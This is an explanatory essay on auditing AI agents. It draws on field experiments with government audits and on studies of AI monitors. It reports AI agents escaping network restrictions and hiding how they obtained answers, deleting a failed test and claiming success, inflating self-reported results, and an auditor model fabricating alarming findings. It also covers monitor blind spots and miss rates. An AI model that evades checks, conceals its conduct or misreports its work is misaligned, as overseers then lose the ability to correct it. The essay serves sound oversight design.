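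An owner who is looking for a particular harm needs far fewer checks. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions a week, of which 200 are refusals of refunds, and 100 of those refusals are improper. That is 1% of all decisions but half of the refusals, so checking five random refusals gives a 97% chance of finding at least one improper one. But checking only refusals would miss the list of addresses anyone can open, so some of the sample should come from everything the agent does.

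Small samples can also catch rare problems if they are repeated. Suppose the owner reads 20 randomly chosen refund conversations every week, and 1% of all refund conversations contain an improper refusal. The owner will find the first one after about five and a half weeks on average, even if the refusals raise profit.

### Roads, factories and town halls

The best field evidence on audits that don't depend on results comes from government. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. The central government's audit agency normally had about a 4% chance of auditing any one village. Before construction began, officials in 283 of the villages learned that an audit was certain. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

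To measure theft, engineers dug into each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also surveyed local prices and wages, then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. On average, about 24% of the money was missing. Making an audit certain reduced this share by about eight percentage points.

Results-based supervision would have struggled here, because a new road with too little gravel looks much like any other. But almost 20% of spending was still unaccounted for in the audited villages, perhaps because most of the auditors' findings concerned procedure and few could have proved a crime. Officials in these villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, so some of the corruption may have changed form. Olken still judged the audits worth their cost.

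The experiment compared a near-certain audit with a rare one, so an owner can't infer from it what a one-in-ten chance of an audit would achieve. People in the villages also knew the threat was real, because auditors visited one village in each treated subdistrict during construction.

California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign of lost jobs or sales.

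Selecting workplaces at random makes it easier to tell from such figures whether inspections help. Most inspections follow an accident or a complaint, and a workplace that has just had a terrible year will usually have a better one next, even without an inspection. An owner who audits an agent only after bad weeks has the same problem, because profit will tend to recover whether or not the audit helped.

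Brazil's federal government began choosing towns for audit by public lottery in 2003. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Avis, Ferraz and Finan found about 8% less corruption in towns that had already been audited than in towns facing their first audit. They attribute this mainly to the fear of legal consequences. Zamboni and Litschig's *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (2018) studied a temporary increase of about 20 percentage points in a town's yearly risk of an audit. Irregular purchasing fell, but the researchers found no effect on the quality of health services. This may be because auditors can check a tender against the rules more easily than they can judge a clinic. The shop's owner should likewise expect more from audits of refunds, which have a written policy, than from audits of tone.

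### When the audited party is software

Village officials who were audited had to face their neighbours, and Brazilian mayors risked prosecution. Neither pressure applies to an AI agent, but its developer can use audit findings to retrain it.

Where audits do feed into training, checking a very small share of an agent's work could be enough to deter misconduct. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, start from the standard rule that audits deter misconduct when the chance of an audit multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. The penalty for people is limited because they have only so much to lose and can decline the job. A model's developer can set a much higher penalty because the developer writes the training objective. If misconduct gains the agent one point and exposure loses it 100, auditing slightly more than 1% of its work is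 enough.

Gans and Holden attach two conditions. The evidence must survive the agent's attempts to hide it, and the agent must be unable to learn in advance which work the auditor will pick. An owner can partly meet both by storing the records where the agent has no write access and drawing the sample after the work is finished.

The first condition failed badly in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Gans and Holden, many of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by forbidden means. They carried on because they expected somebody to check how they had got the answers and wanted to defeat that check, although no such check existed. Expecting an audit did change the agents' behaviour, but much of the change was an effort to hide what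 they had done.

Gans and Holden conclude that stronger auditing makes the remaining violations better hidden. They prefer to reduce what an agent gains from misconduct if it can erase the evidence, for example by giving it credit for stopping. In the shop, this could mean the agent loses nothing by reporting that it can't reach the profit target honestly.

Most shop owners can't retrain the model, so for them a random audit is mainly a way to find misconduct. If fifty shops run the same model with the same instructions, a fault in one agent is probably present in the rest, so six checks at each shop can be pooled into 300. Villages lacked this advantage because each had its own officials. Pooling works less well once the agents have built up different notes and histories, which can change their behaviour.

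### Looking into the best weeks

Economic theory supports auditing good results in some conditions, such as when an agent can inflate the metric. These audits are also easy to add to an existing trigger for bad results. Suppose the larger shop, whose weekly profit averages $100,000, audits after any week above $120,000 as well as any week below $80,000. When nothing is wrong, each happens about once in 44 weeks. If refused refunds add $10,000 a week, profit exceeds $120,000 about once in six weeks, but falls below $80,000 only about once in 741.

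The upper trigger doesn't help detect the leaked addresses, because they don't affect profit, and it doesn't help the owner notice overpayments any sooner. Using both triggers also doubles the rate of false alarms, to about one every 22 weeks. Some of these will come from honest successes, such as a popular coat.

The same idea works for suppliers. An owner who audited the best performers first would have started with the cheating supplier in the advertising example, and eBay would have started with the two affiliates who went to prison.

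In a good week, unlike a bad one, the auditor has to ask where the extra money came from, and can usually split it into more orders, higher prices, cheaper stock and fewer refunds. Barings' managers never pursued that question about Leeson's profits. A gain that builds up slowly, like the one at German petrol stations, may never look unusual if the owner keeps raising the target to match recent results.

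### A second number to watch

Profit reflects everything the agent does, so a change in one kind of decision is easy to miss. A second metric can isolate that decision. Suppose the larger shop receives 400 refund claims a week, averaging $40, and normally refuses 10% of them. If the agent starts refusing 20%, weekly profit rises by about $1,600, far too little to notice. But refusals rise from 40 to 80 a week, when chance alone would normally move them by only about six, so the owner can see the problem on the first Monday.

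Other useful numbers for the shop include:

- **Complaints per thousand orders.** A rise can warn of rude replies months before the customers fail to return.
- **Price spread.** This is the gap between the highest and lowest price that customers paid for the same item on the same day. It would have exposed a practice like Instacart's price tests, but it stays at zero when an agent overcharges everybody equally.
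- **Margin compared with cost.** A lasting rise with no change in demand is a reason to ask about collusion.

Each extra metric adds false alarms. If the owner watches ten unrelated metrics and each one passes its limit by chance in 2.3% of weeks, at least one will do so in about one week out of five. When only one metric looks odd, it is sensible to read a few of the decisions behind it before ordering a full audit.

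The bigger danger is that a second metric becomes a target. If the owner tells the agent to keep refusals below 10%, the agent can comply by leaving claims unanswered. These don't count as refusals, but the customers still get no refund. Agents in the vending tests ignored many requests even though no one had set such a target. As with the audit trigger, the owner is better off leaving the number out of the agent's instructions.

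An agent's self-reported figures are very unreliable once something depends on them. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) models an agent that earns a bonus for each success it claims, and shows that its best policy is to claim success every time unless somebody verifies the result. In Su's simulations, a scheme that tied the agent's resources to verified results cut the rate of gaming from 33.3% to 11.5%. The scheme changed the agent's computing budget as well as the checks, and the simulation used no real agents, so the size of the drop is only suggestive.

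Auditors can game their metric too. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an AI auditor to investigate other models. They first rewarded it using a score for how concerning its findings were, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and they had to include harmless models in training to keep false alarms rare. A human auditor whose bonus depends on the number of cases found has a similar incentive.

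### Customers the agent never serves

A holdout can correct false credit for sales, as eBay's experiments with search advertising did. A standing holdout is permanent, so it can also reveal harm that takes months to reduce profit.

Suppose a person answers one in ten of the shop's customers and the agent answers the rest. Out of 10,000 customers, 40% of those the person answered buy again within six months, compared with 36% of those the agent answered. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in fifty, so the owner has good reason to read the agent's replies. With only 1,000 customers, chance would produce it more than two times in five, so small shops may have too few customers for the comparison to be useful.

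The holdout costs money as long as it lasts, since a person has to do work the agent could have done. It can also make misconduct look like good performance. If the agent refuses valid refunds and the person grants them, the agent's customers will look more profitable, at least for a while. The holdout also can't measure harm to anyone outside the comparison, such as a supplier the agent lies to.

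### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists call searching for misconduct "police patrol" oversight and waiting for someone to report it "fire alarm" oversight. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz used these terms in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) to describe how the US Congress supervises government agencies. In a police patrol, Congress checks a sample of an agency's work for violations. With fire alarms, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to spot violations themselves and complain to the agency, the courts or Congress.

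McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators were sensible to prefer fire alarms to patrols. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time checking work that has nothing wrong with it, and they miss any violation outside their sample. With fire alarms, the people who care about a violation report it and do much of the work of finding it. McCubbins and Schwartz thought that critics who saw few patrols had wrongly concluded that Congress was neglecting its job.

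A profit trigger starts an audit only when the owner loses money. A complaint channel lets other people trigger one too. Customers can report refused refunds and rude replies. A supplier can report that the agent kept a duplicate shipment, and an honest advertising supplier may protest when it loses its budget to one that cheats.

Auditing only after bad outcomes depends on people knowing they have been harmed. A supplier that gives a discount to match an invented quote has no reason to doubt it, and an overpaid supplier won't want to complain.

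Olken's experiment also tested whether complaints from villagers would reduce missing money. In some villages, his team sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials explained their spending. In others, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form, which villagers could drop in a sealed box. Attendance rose by about 40%, and the forms produced hundreds of comments per village, but neither measure had a clear effect on missing money overall. The invitations reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up about three-quarters of the cost. Olken suggests that workers had a personal reason to check their pay, while villagers could leave it to others to check the materials.

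The comment forms helped in some cases, but only when schools handed them out and the village government had no part in it. Similarly, if the shop's agent answers the mail, a customer who complains to the usual address is complaining to the agent. The owner needs a separate address that the agent cannot read or answer, and a person who acts on the complaints sent there. In the vending arena, nobody acted on messages sent to the management address, and misconduct continued.

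A reanalysis of Olken's data makes the results for complaints look better. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, found that the invitations and forms substantially reduced missing money in villages without an audit, but the effect disappeared in audited villages. They argue that a credible audit can discourage people from keeping watch. If so, complaint channels are most useful to owners who don't audit, and complaints may become less informative once an owner starts auditing.

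Most unhappy customers never file a complaint, but they often show their annoyance in the conversation. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models to read users' responses for signs that a model did something wrong and then diagnose the problem. This can reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for, but it still relies on the user noticing that something went wrong.

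### Monitors that read every log

A shop that made 10,000 decisions a week could never have afforded to have a person read them all, but it may be able to afford an AI monitor that does. If each decision takes 2,000 tokens to describe and the monitor costs $2 per million tokens, reading all of them costs $40 a week, less than a third of the $150 that one audit cost in the earlier example.

Longer records cost far more to audit. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the independent investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. This audit followed a very bad outcome, and the investigators worried that the AI's account might be inaccurate.

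Continuous monitoring is already routine at the largest AI companies. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a layered system. Probes first check the model's internal activity for warning signs. A second model then reviews what the agent did, an investigative agent looks further, and an automated investigation follows before people respond. OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors all the work Astra does with tools for outside customers, at "significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

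Layered auditing saves money because most conduct is harmless and a cheap check can dismiss it. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a simple gate that decides when a language model should audit an agent. In two simulated systems, the gate cut token use by more than 80%, and the auditor still detected every attack. Like a profit trigger, the gate waits for a sign, but it looks for one in the agent's actions. Two simulations are a small test, and the honest runs did not include the legitimate but sensitive actions most likely to cause false alarms.

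False alarms are the main practical difficulty, because misconduct is usually rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. Suppose misconduct occurs in 2% of 10,000 sessions, and a monitor flags 98% of those sessions and 3% of the honest ones. It raises 196 true alarms and 294 false ones. If misconduct occurs in only 0.1% of sessions, the same monitor raises about ten true alarms and 300 false ones.

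These proportions are realistic. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which GPT-5, by now an old model, caught 98% of cases where agents had cheated on their tasks, and gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. A second, more careful check can remove many of the false alarms. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms in the first example and kept 90% of the real cases, a person would have about 15 false alarms and 176 real cases to read. OpenAI seems to have made the workload manageable. AINews reports that an earlier version of OpenAI's system reviewed tens of millions of agent runs in about five months and sent people roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or about seven a day.

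A monitor may raise few alerts because agents are behaving well or because it misses bad behaviour, so someone outside the system has to test it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks in July and August 2026. Rein and Kaufman (2026) had access to the company's code and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reports several weaknesses in the system as it stood on July 21, before changes that OpenAI was already making.

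*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimates of how much eligible traffic the monitor could see: 99.2% for OpenAI's internal coding tool and roughly 75% to 94% for another route by which staff ran agents. A monitor that catches 98% of the misconduct it reads, but reads only 75% of the work, catches about 74% overall. An owner should therefore begin by checking whether the logs cover every channel the agent can use, including any account it opened for itself.

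Even an auditor that checks every run will have trouble detecting cheating from the results when the cheating barely changes them. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* found that an automated audit missed 38 of 505 cases (7.5%) in which agents cheated to improve a score. The miss rate was much higher for some models, such as GLM-5.2 at 27%. In the missed cases, the agent's reported score typically differed from the true one by only 0.01, compared with 0.08 in the cases the audit caught.

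The agent's reasoning may also become less useful to a monitor. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, although it also behaved better overall. This gives the shop another reason to have the monitor compare messages, prices and payments with the written rules. The monitor needs the 30-day return policy, for example, to recognise when the agent wrongly refuses a return.

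### Whose messages the auditor reads

Auditing every log means reading every customer's messages. Some customers mention an illness, a pregnancy or a divorce when they explain a return, and they don't expect the shop's owner to study it. Reading a random sample of 300 conversations out of 10,000 exposes 3% of them. European data protection law requires firms to use no more personal data than they need for their purpose, which favours sampling when a sample is enough.

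With an automated monitor, people may not need to read most customers' conversations, but the monitor often sends them to another company. The shop can remove names and addresses before sending the conversations, and have people read only those that the monitor flags or the random draw selects. Removing these details may hide the agent's lies more than its mistakes, because an auditor sometimes needs the customer's name to match a message with a payment.

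Deleting the rest quickly would protect customers further, but it would leave a late audit without evidence. If the shop keeps everything, it creates a second store of personal details that somebody could leave unsecured.
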